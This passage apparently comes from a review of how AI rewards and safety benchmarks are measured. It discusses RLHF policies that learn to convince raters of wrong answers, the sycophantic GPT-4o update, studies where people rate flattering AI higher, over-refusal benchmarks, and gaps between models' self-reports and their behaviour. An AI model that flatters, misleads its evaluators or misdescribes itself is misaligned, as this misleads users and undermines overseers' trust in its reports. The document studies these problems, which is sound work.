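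The two teams also use different definitions. Wen and colleagues predicted that approval would rise out of proportion to correctness, even if correctness didn't fall. A policy whose training reward climbs while its accuracy stays near chance could still fit that prediction. Testing whether it does would require human raters, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also didn't rerun the reading task with its own reward model or retrain the programming model, partly because each run with full stories took eight large processors about three days.

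They did inspect the code for the programming task, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that the limited information was deliberate, because people who evaluate outputs in practice also see only part of the information they need. They added that human judges in an earlier study had also worked without the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentions this choice and that the earlier judges had other aids.

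The reply is reasonable for the reward model. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes and the raters had three, so a reward model trained on their judgments would also reflect an incomplete reading of the story. The reply is much less convincing for the policy, because a developer may be unable to give raters more time but has no reason to withhold the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

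The fault in the training code doesn't invalidate the human measurements. People with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, so approval can rise a long way without any gain in correctness. But the reading task no longer supports the stronger claim that standard RLHF produces this result, because a developer following normal practice would have given both models the text. The programming result is more reliable, since most problem descriptions were complete and passing two tests is at least some evidence that a program works, but the experiment still needs to be rerun with longer limits.

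The two teams mostly agree about the numbers but disagree about what the experiment measured. The finding that approval rose and correctness didn't shows that RLHF teaches models to mislead people only if the training resembled ordinary RLHF. No further analysis of the ratings could have tested that assumption. Chandna and colleagues tested it by looking at how the models took the test, much as Cronbach and Meehl had advised psychologists to observe people taking tests.

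### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The training in the next example was certainly realistic, because it produced a commercial product, but far less was measured. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model for many ChatGPT users. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

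OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

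Before OpenAI launched the update, tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

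The live trial was less independent of the training than it may have seemed. OpenAI's trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward also came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If people click thumbs-up when a model flatters them, a policy trained on clicks will flatter more and then do well in a trial that counts clicks. Campbell and Fiske would call the agreement between the reward and the trial a method effect.

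The expert testers' judgement was also human. They knew the company's written principles for how its models should behave, which explicitly discourage sycophancy, and they had long conversations with the model instead of reacting to one reply. In this case their informed judgement conflicted with the quick ratings and was right.

OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when user trials look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try models early. In its first account, it also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities.

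OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and published no figures. Although it tests changes separately before combining them, it didn't report how much the reward from clicks contributed to the sycophancy compared with the other changes, which included newer data and updates to how the model uses memory. The episode shows that developers may have to withdraw a model within days even if it did well in user trials, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy.

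### Whether people rate flattering answers higher

Controlled experiments can isolate factors that the GPT-4o update mixed together. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions.

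Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to it. After the live chat, those who had talked to it were 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 per cent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Some participants described such models as "objective" or "fair".

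The imagined disputes are the better test of whether approval tracks correctness because they come with a verdict from Reddit users, whereas nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts. That verdict is only a rough standard, though. Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the experiments show that people prefer affirmation to disapproval, which is less surprising than a preference for affirmation over impartial advice would be.

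Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral model that presented several perspectives without taking sides, and gave all their models the same instructions about tone. In one study, 500 people talked to an affirming, a neutral and a challenging model, without labels and in random order, and chose which they would most like to continue with. The affirming model was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

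Another of their studies shows why a single rating can mislead. After discussing a personal problem, 391 people rated either the affirming or the neutral model on four kinds of support. The affirming model scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on making them feel valued and 0.54 higher on emotional support. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, which could easily be chance. People could distinguish feeling supported from getting useful information when the researchers asked about each separately, but a thumbs-up button combines the two into one rating.

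The preference lasted beyond a first conversation. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those assigned the affirming model found their conversations more helpful than those assigned the neutral one did, and felt increasingly understood. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), which a rating collected at the end of each chat would have missed.

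None of this measures factual accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured it, along with user ratings, for one language model under four sets of instructions. The *objective* version was told to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful, two sycophantic versions were told to agree with the user mildly or strongly, and a baseline had no special instructions. Each version answered factual questions with and without a simulated user who kept pushing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, then rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher each version scored than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

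| Version | Accuracy, plain questions | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The plain and pressured questions come from different benchmarks, so the first two columns can't be compared. People least liked the version that was most accurate under pressure. Their ratings also didn't distinguish the other three versions, even though accuracy under pressure fell from about 60 per cent to 9. A developer who relied on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the ordinary model to one that abandons nearly every right answer when a user objects.

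That comparison is limited because the participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the factual mistakes. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the objective version because it disagreed or because of how it disagreed. They also tested the four versions as writing tutors with 198 other people. Feedback from the objective version led people to add about 15 words to an email, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. The final emails were no better, so on this easy task the more reliable assistant had no measurable advantage for people to notice.

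*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured performance and approval on the same, harder task. In the study, 24 novices debugged two machine learning programs, one with a chatbot that supported their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. They did significantly worse with the supportive chatbot and kept more of their mistaken beliefs. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71 per cent said they had noticed no difference. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a moderate preference for either chatbot. Even so, the similar ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that approval reliably follows usefulness.

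### When flattery stops working

People don't always prefer a more flattering reply. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in personal relationships, each followed by a reply at one of five levels, from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell as the praise became excessive. The decline was clearest for work conflicts. For relationship conflicts, the most extravagant replies seemed warmer than the sycophantic ones one level below.

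This is compatible with the other experiments. Comparing affirmation with disapproval can't reveal a peak between them. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions did no better than their baseline, as expected if ordinary models are already near the peak. That baseline agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 per cent of the time, on questions where 50 per cent would be neutral. Participants in Yu and Rau's study were also judging flattery aimed at someone in a story, and answering six questions about sycophancy for each reply may have made them wary of it.

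The peak in approval gives developers some protection, because a policy trained on approval isn't rewarded for absurd flattery. But the policy can still drift towards as much agreement as people will accept without becoming suspicious, which is the amount they are least likely to report.

Length and style can also raise approval. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive or verbose, and describe a policy trained on votes from a question-and-answer site that learned to write longer answers of lower quality. The bias can also come from the reward model rather than the raters, as it did when Stiennon and colleagues' reward model favoured long summaries and their labelers didn't. Cheng and colleagues separated style from content by writing their replies in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant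 effect on people's ratings of a reply's quality or on how right they felt afterwards, so warmth alone doesn't explain the appeal of affirmation.

### Whether better-informed raters would close the gap

Defenders of human judgement can reply that these studies discredit only the judgement of people who are hurried or flattered. Wen and colleagues' reading task supports them, because its correct answers are also human verdicts, so the gap is between 35 people who had three minutes each and small groups who had as long as they wanted. OpenAI's expert testers also noticed something that did not show up in the click data. When Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model the whole story, the training reward and accuracy rose together.

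The last result also shows that careful raters aren't enough. Wen and colleagues' reward model for the reading task learned from people who had no time limit, yet the policy trained on it had the highest error rate in the study, 58.5 per cent. A plausible reason is that the reward model never received the story. A careful reader might reject an argument because the story contradicts it, but a reward model without the story can learn only what rejected arguments tend to sound like. The reward model needs the information that made the raters' judgements good, as well as the judgements themselves.

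More time would probably help on the reading task, but nobody has shown how much. Wen and colleagues leave raters of different abilities to future work, and the obvious experiment is to have people judge the same outputs with three minutes, fifteen minutes and an hour. The benefit is less certain for programs. The programming raters were already experienced and tried slightly harder on the trained model's code, yet they made more errors on it. An extra hour would help only if they used it to find a test that the program fails. More time also can't help a judge whose evidence leaves out what happened, as with Lang and colleagues' blank log.

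Software could supply some of what raters lack, but it needs testing on the failures that training actually produces. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had recognized flawed code almost perfectly when the code came from a model deliberately trained to write it, but on their own RLHF-trained model the detector did little better than chance.

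Warnings may do even less. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and thought it was of lower quality, but affirming replies made both groups equally sure that they were in the right.

The raters in the live chats knew more about their own conflicts than any outside expert could, but they also had a stake in the answer. Similarly, the tenant whose post the website summarizes knows exactly how the window broke, but would probably still vote for the summary that leaves it out. Someone without a stake in the dispute might judge the advice better despite knowing less.

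## Whether existing alignment tests measure what they name

Human judges may lack time, evidence or impartiality, so developers also use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Designers usually name a benchmark after a property, such as truthfulness, bias or refusal, but it may measure something else. Since 2024, several teams have tested whether benchmarks match their names by checking which scores rise and fall together across models.

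### Safety scores that follow general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They ran 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to one number. This number is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, and it captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in the twelve benchmarks. They then compared it with the models' safety scores, arranged so that higher means safer.

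| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning visitors' votes | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

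For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, though the comparison is a little unfair because a combination of twelve tests is less noisy than any one of them. A developer could still raise scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. The correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also suggest that, when models are compared, human approval is hard to separate from ability.

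A property can still be important when the correlation is high, since a model has to know the truth to tell it. The researchers also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

They also found that the same score can be suitable for one comparison and misleading for another. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between stated probabilities and actual outcomes. It works reasonably well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model. Across models, it correlated with accuracy at 0.96, because a model that is right more often gets a better score even if its confidence is no better a guide to when it is wrong. A measure of calibration error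 alone correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

### Forty-eight benchmarks under eleven labels

Desai and colleagues extended the question from general ability to eleven concepts, four for capability and seven for safety. They ran 53 models from 31 families on their 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median, and four on which a model's rank seemed to depend on whether it followed the required answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they computed the rank correlation between the two benchmarks' orderings of the models, which is 1 if the orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

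Benchmarks with the same capability label agreed fairly well, but the average correlation between those with the same safety label was 0.29 lower. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognizing unsafe text), many pairs had correlations close to zero or below it. A developer who picks a different "bias" benchmark may therefore get an almost unrelated ranking of the same models.

By contrast, excluding summarization, capability benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly as those with the same label, so a high score for "reasoning" was hardly distinguishable from a high score for "knowledge". Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. This agrees with Ren and colleagues, but the average difference in correlation was only 0.04.

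Total scores can hide a lot of detail, so Desai and colleagues also examined answers to individual questions. They used a formula from educational testing with the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, except that it compares a model with a question instead of comparing two outputs. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the question's difficulty and the model's *latent trait*, the unobserved property that all the questions are supposed to measure.

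For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways. One version gave each model a single trait for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate trait for each. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, separate traits should add little. The table shows how much separate traits improved the prediction. Predictions are scored by the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5.

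| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability label, average | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety label, average | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark differ less than two reasoning benchmarks do. Safety benchmarks with the same label differ nearly three times as much as capability benchmarks with the same label. However, all the improvements are small, and the formula assumes each benchmark measures only one thing. Desai and colleagues treat a poor result as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not as proof it is invalid.

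### Agreement that comes from the scorer

Scores on two benchmarks may correlate because the benchmarks share a format, which Campbell and Fiske would call a method effect. Desai and colleagues looked for this among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a score format. The formats were multiple choice, free text that had to match a reference answer, and free text graded by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the researchers reduced the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to about zero.

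These coefficients are less decisive than they look, because every benchmark in the comparison that used a language-model judge tested refusal. The effect of a test's format can be separated from the effect of what it tests only in exceptions such as the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, a refusal benchmark that ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests.

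A comparison within bias benchmarks avoids that problem. If "gender bias" is a distinct property, two gender-bias tests by different designers should agree more than a gender-bias test and a race-bias test by the same designers. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between tests of different biases from the same benchmark than between tests of the same bias from different benchmarks.

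Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of a benchmark's prompts from the effect of its scorer. They had 13 open models answer every prompt once in five benchmarks of harmful requests, all with categories based on AI providers' usage policies. Each benchmark's scorer then graded all the answers, including those to the other benchmarks' prompts. Because the scorers graded the same answers, any difference between their grades came from the scoring.

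When models answered the prompts in the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97 per cent of the answers unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, rated about 12 per cent of the same answers unsafe. Across the whole experiment, a model's unsafe rate typically had a standard deviation of 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, so the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

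Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied Campbell and Fiske's same-method test, with categories of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. A category passes if its scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly than scores for different categories on the same benchmark. Four of the ten categories passed. Fraud did best, with a correlation of 0.84 across benchmarks and 0.81 across categories within a benchmark. Privacy did worst, at 0.29 and 0.69, and political campaigning and hate did little better.

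The passes and the narrow failures probably shouldn't be treated as different results. Adult content passed by 0.006 and malware failed by 0.027, and 13 models are too few to establish differences that small. The choice of models also made the test harder to pass. Three were versions modified to remove their tendency to refuse, and two of those ranked among the four least safe under every combination of prompts and scorer. Models like these look unsafe in every category, which raises the correlations between categories.

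The failures for privacy, political campaigning and hate are too large to explain this way. The researchers read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most. One was a question about how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers penalized any substantial explanation, while others objected only to step-by-step instructions. The scorers were applying different definitions of harm, so making them more accurate would not make them agree.

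### A doubtful label and a sound one

Desai and colleagues also devised a test for a single benchmark that may be mislabelled. Their *relabelling statistic* is the benchmark's average absolute correlation with benchmarks for the concept it is suspected of measuring, minus its average absolute correlation with the other benchmarks that share its current label. A positive result favours the new label.

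They applied the test to BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right response is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons carelessly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). Ren and colleagues had found that scores on the BBQ questions that supply enough information to answer correlated with general ability at 0.77, while scores on the ambiguous ones correlated with it at −0.37.

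The result matters because OpenAI reported only one of the study's bias measures for GPT-5, the accuracy score, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better reasoning alone could have improved that score.

A second benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, gave a similar result. It asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, race and education, then compares the predictions across groups. Its scores correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias, by 0.14, perhaps because a model that knows more about real inequality makes more unequal predictions. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on BBQ because Desai and colleagues chose the hypothesis after seeing the correlations they used to test it, whereas an earlier study had suggested the BBQ hypothesis.

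Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks show that tests can distinguish one trait from another. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model declines harmful requests. A model that declines everything would get a perfect score on them, so designers added over-refusal benchmarks, which use harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on the two kinds, where higher means better behaviour, correlated at −0.42 on average, and treating them as separate traits helped more for this pair than for any other. In the relabelling test, the current label of OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, also beat every capability label by at least 0.52.

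The negative correlation could come from one underlying property rather than two. If models differed only in how readily they refuse, the most cautious would do best on refusal and worst on over-refusal, and the correlation would be strongly negative. The single-trait formula can't represent such an inverse relationship, which may account for part of the 0.062. The two tests are useful together either way, because only a model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests can do well on both.

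### A high score for no judgement at all

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audits four benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each was unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out.

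R-Judge's main score, F1, combines *precision*, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with *recall*, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision is simply the share $p$ of records that are unsafe. Its score is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

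In R-Judge, $p$ is 0.527, so this strategy scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The model o3-mini correctly cleared 97 per cent of the harmless records and scored 0.702, barely above the constant answer. F1 does not directly count harmless records that are correctly cleared. Under balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on harmless and unsafe records, the constant answer scores 0.5.

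This check doesn't require a second benchmark. Like training on a coin toss, it shows how much of a result a developer could get without the property being tested.

The benchmarks also ranked the models very differently. Among the 18 that completed three of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm but cleared the smallest share of harmless records on R-Judge, at 4 per cent. One possible reason is that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favours weak agents. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer can't substitute one score for another when choosing a model. They don't call any of the benchmarks invalid, because each tests a different behaviour.

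The researchers did find some convergent evidence. After adjustment for the models' general knowledge, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so they should agree. Both also used graders from OpenAI, which could create a method effect, but the correlation fell only to 0.67 when the researchers substituted a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

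### Preferences that change with the question

Some researchers try to measure what a model prefers, such as whether it would rather keep or lose human oversight. Their findings conflict, and they have used different models, questions and formats. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the models and topics fixed and varied only the format. It tested eight models on 15 outcomes, including shutdown, criticism and loss of memory between conversations, in five formats with five repetitions. In the first format, the model chooses between two situations. In the next two, it is offered points for accepting an outcome at rising intensity, and the test records where it stops. In the fourth, it gives an exchange rate between outcomes, and in the fifth, it predicts its own choice.

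Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. For the other five, Hung separated the variation in scores between models that stayed the same in every format (variance 0.028) from the variation that changed with the format (variance 0.196). The format-dependent variation made up 87.6 per cent of the two combined. In 200 simulated studies where format had no real effect, that share averaged 28 per cent and never exceeded 44 per cent.

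The variances also show how well a new set of formats would reproduce a model's profile of preferences. With $n$ formats and $k$ repetitions, the *generalizability coefficient* is

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{n} + \dfrac{0.3279}{nk}}$$

where 0.3279 is the variation between repetitions. For Hung's five formats and five repetitions, $G$ is 0.35. For one format used once, it is 0.05. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

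That figure assumes that new formats would differ as much as these five did on average, but the five fall into groups. The forced choice between two situations and the prediction of that choice ranked outcomes almost identically (correlation 0.99), and the two points games correlated at 0.86. The forced choice correlated with the points games at only 0.01 and −0.29. A researcher could therefore add many similar formats and get excellent agreement without learning whether that agreement extends to a different kind of question.

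Human oversight scored 0.89 and was the only outcome to reach 0.80 on its own. This was the highest of 15 estimates from five models, so chance may have raised it. Hung could not distinguish stable differences between models from noise for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the option to leave a distressing conversation.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a more stable result. The study gave 20 models scenarios about cultural values, each with two legitimate options. A model's score could move by more than a fifth of the scale with the role or topic, but the models' ranking largely held across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures. The two findings are compatible because *GYROval* always asked for a choice between two options. It kept to one format partly because another study had found a median rank correlation of 0.04 between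 questionnaire answers and free-text completions from the same models. The ranking may be reliable for that format without predicting what the models would do in another.

### Few models, and many of them related

Campbell and Fiske worked with samples of people, who are numerous and mostly unrelated, but model studies have few models to test, and many of those are related. In the agent audit, the first seven models suggested a trade-off. Models that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at clearing harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Two unrelated rankings of seven items will have a correlation of at least 0.64 in size about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size.

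Related models make the problem worse. A standard formula from survey research, which Didenko and colleagues cite, estimates how much information a clustered sample loses. With an average of $\bar{n}$ models per group and a correlation of $\rho$ within groups, the sample is worth its size divided by

$$1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

The 18 models in the audit came from eight developers, an average of 2.25 each. If models from the same developer correlated at 0.5, the divisor would be 1.63, and the 18 models would provide about as much information as 11 unrelated ones. Didenko and colleagues also warn that with 11 to 20 models, significance tests designed to give false positives 5 per cent of the time give them 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

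In a small sample, failure to detect a correlation is also easily mistaken for evidence that two tests measure different things (discriminant validity). Wang and colleagues found no link between the safety scores and success at ordinary tasks after adjusting for general knowledge. But their sample could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so they don't claim that the safety benchmarks measure something distinct from competence.

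The usual remedy is to check whether a result depends on particular models. Desai and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole model families, so that five versions of one model don't count as five independent observations. They also repeated nine main results separately on models released before October 2024 and on later ones. Eight held in both groups, and the ninth kept its direction but became too uncertain to confirm. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models, at 0.38 compared with 0.21 for the older ones. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.02 with all developers included, but removing one developer at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39, so even the absence of a trade-off isn't firmly established.

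These checks assume that analysts know which models are related. In Hung's data, two models built on the same Llama weights had preference profiles that correlated at only 0.05, though this may be noise because one of them gave mostly unusable answers. The profiles of GLM and Kimi, which come from different Chinese companies, correlated at 0.95. This suggests that grouping models by developer can miss strong similarities.

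### One ability behind many scores

Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. General ability may similarly cause models' scores on different tests to correlate. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. When one factor is that strong, almost any two tests that reward ability will seem to measure the same thing.

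*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) concludes that, even if a model plainly solves mathematical problems, researchers have no grounds for treating mathematical reasoning as a separate capability until the tests show both convergence and discrimination. It also suggests that the dominant factor may partly reflect model size, and proposes including size in the analysis.

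Desai and colleagues concede that their comparisons between concepts don't allow for general ability. They suggest removing the main factor from every benchmark and comparing what remains. For two tests $x$ and $y$ and a measure of ability $z$, the correlation that remains is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If two honesty tests correlate at 0.70 with each other and at 0.80 with ability, their correlation after controlling for ability is (0.70 − 0.80²)/(1 − 0.80²), or about 0.17, so ability would account for most of their agreement.

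The adjustment depends on how well ability is measured. Wang and colleagues used two knowledge tests, which they acknowledge leave out planning and tool use. The adjustment can also remove too much. Being truthful partly depends on knowing what is true, so a truthfulness score with all ability taken out no longer measures truthfulness as most people understand it. Designers have to decide whether ability is part of the concept before deciding whether to subtract it.

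### Concepts with several parts

Weak agreement between safety benchmarks may also mean that safety is a composite, like the health index whose parts need not correlate. Desai and colleagues accept this possibility and don't treat low correlations as evidence of poor design. They think it is more plausible for safety than for capability, because what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the standard applied. Vague descriptions forced them to use broad labels, so they ask designers to state what a concept includes and excludes.

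Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend limiting claims to categories with evidence, and adding other benchmarks or human review where scorers disagree. A developer could then report fraud results with some confidence while treating a single privacy score as a measure of one benchmark's definition of privacy.

### Questionnaires written for people

Many studies of models' attitudes use questionnaires that psychologists wrote for humans. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality on 17 models and warns against applying such human tests to models. It also argues that models don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis, the standard way of checking that a questionnaire's items measure the same thing.

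A questionnaire can also seem more reliable than it is when models answer it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models stand in for human survey respondents. Their answers were too coherent, varied too little and resembled one another too closely. Consistent answers to related questions are some evidence that a person has a stable attitude, but a model may give them because it has learned which answers usually go together.

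In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether questions written for models would work better. He wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers to the ordinary agree-or-disagree items formed five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards, with reliabilities of at least 0.93.

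He then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary prompts. Human raters judged a sample of 300 replies for the same five properties, and three language models judged all 2,500. The human and model judges agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51. The tested models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09.

Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the gap. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, yet they had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

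Replacing the human questionnaire therefore didn't make the models' self-reports match their behaviour. The two settings still differed, because models answered the questionnaire on a five-point scale but behaved in open conversation. Even within the questionnaire, direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated orders. Contreras concedes that 25 partly related models is a small sample, and estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

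For responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference persisted after he adjusted for length and formatting, though with so few models it could still be partly due to chance. A team that checked the questionnaire only against language-model judges would have thought its responsiveness scale was well supported.

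## How to build a set of measurements that keeps the three properties apart

Contreras avoided that mistake by using human ratings as his main check, because language-model judges might share biases with the models they rated. For similar protection, developers who test rewards need to measure optimizability, semantic fidelity and human approval separately, each in at least two ways, and compare all the results.

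Researchers have published versions of the six basic measurements below, but nobody appears to have made all six on the same set of rewards. The combined design, the predictions for the experiments and the table of diagnoses are proposals that still need testing.

### Six measurements of each reward

The cases here are candidate rewards, instead of children as in the schoolchildren's matrix. Suppose the website has a few dozen candidates for its summarizer, such as reward models trained on different comparisons, language-model judges with different rubrics, and ROUGE. The developers keep the policy and the training method fixed, because optimizability depends on both, and measure every reward in six ways.

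| Property | A: fixed outputs | B: short training run |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizability (T) | Reward variance | Gain in training reward |
| Fidelity (F) | Accuracy on expert-checked pairs | Gain in checked correctness |
| Approval (P) | Agreement with timed raters | Gain in timed raters' approval |

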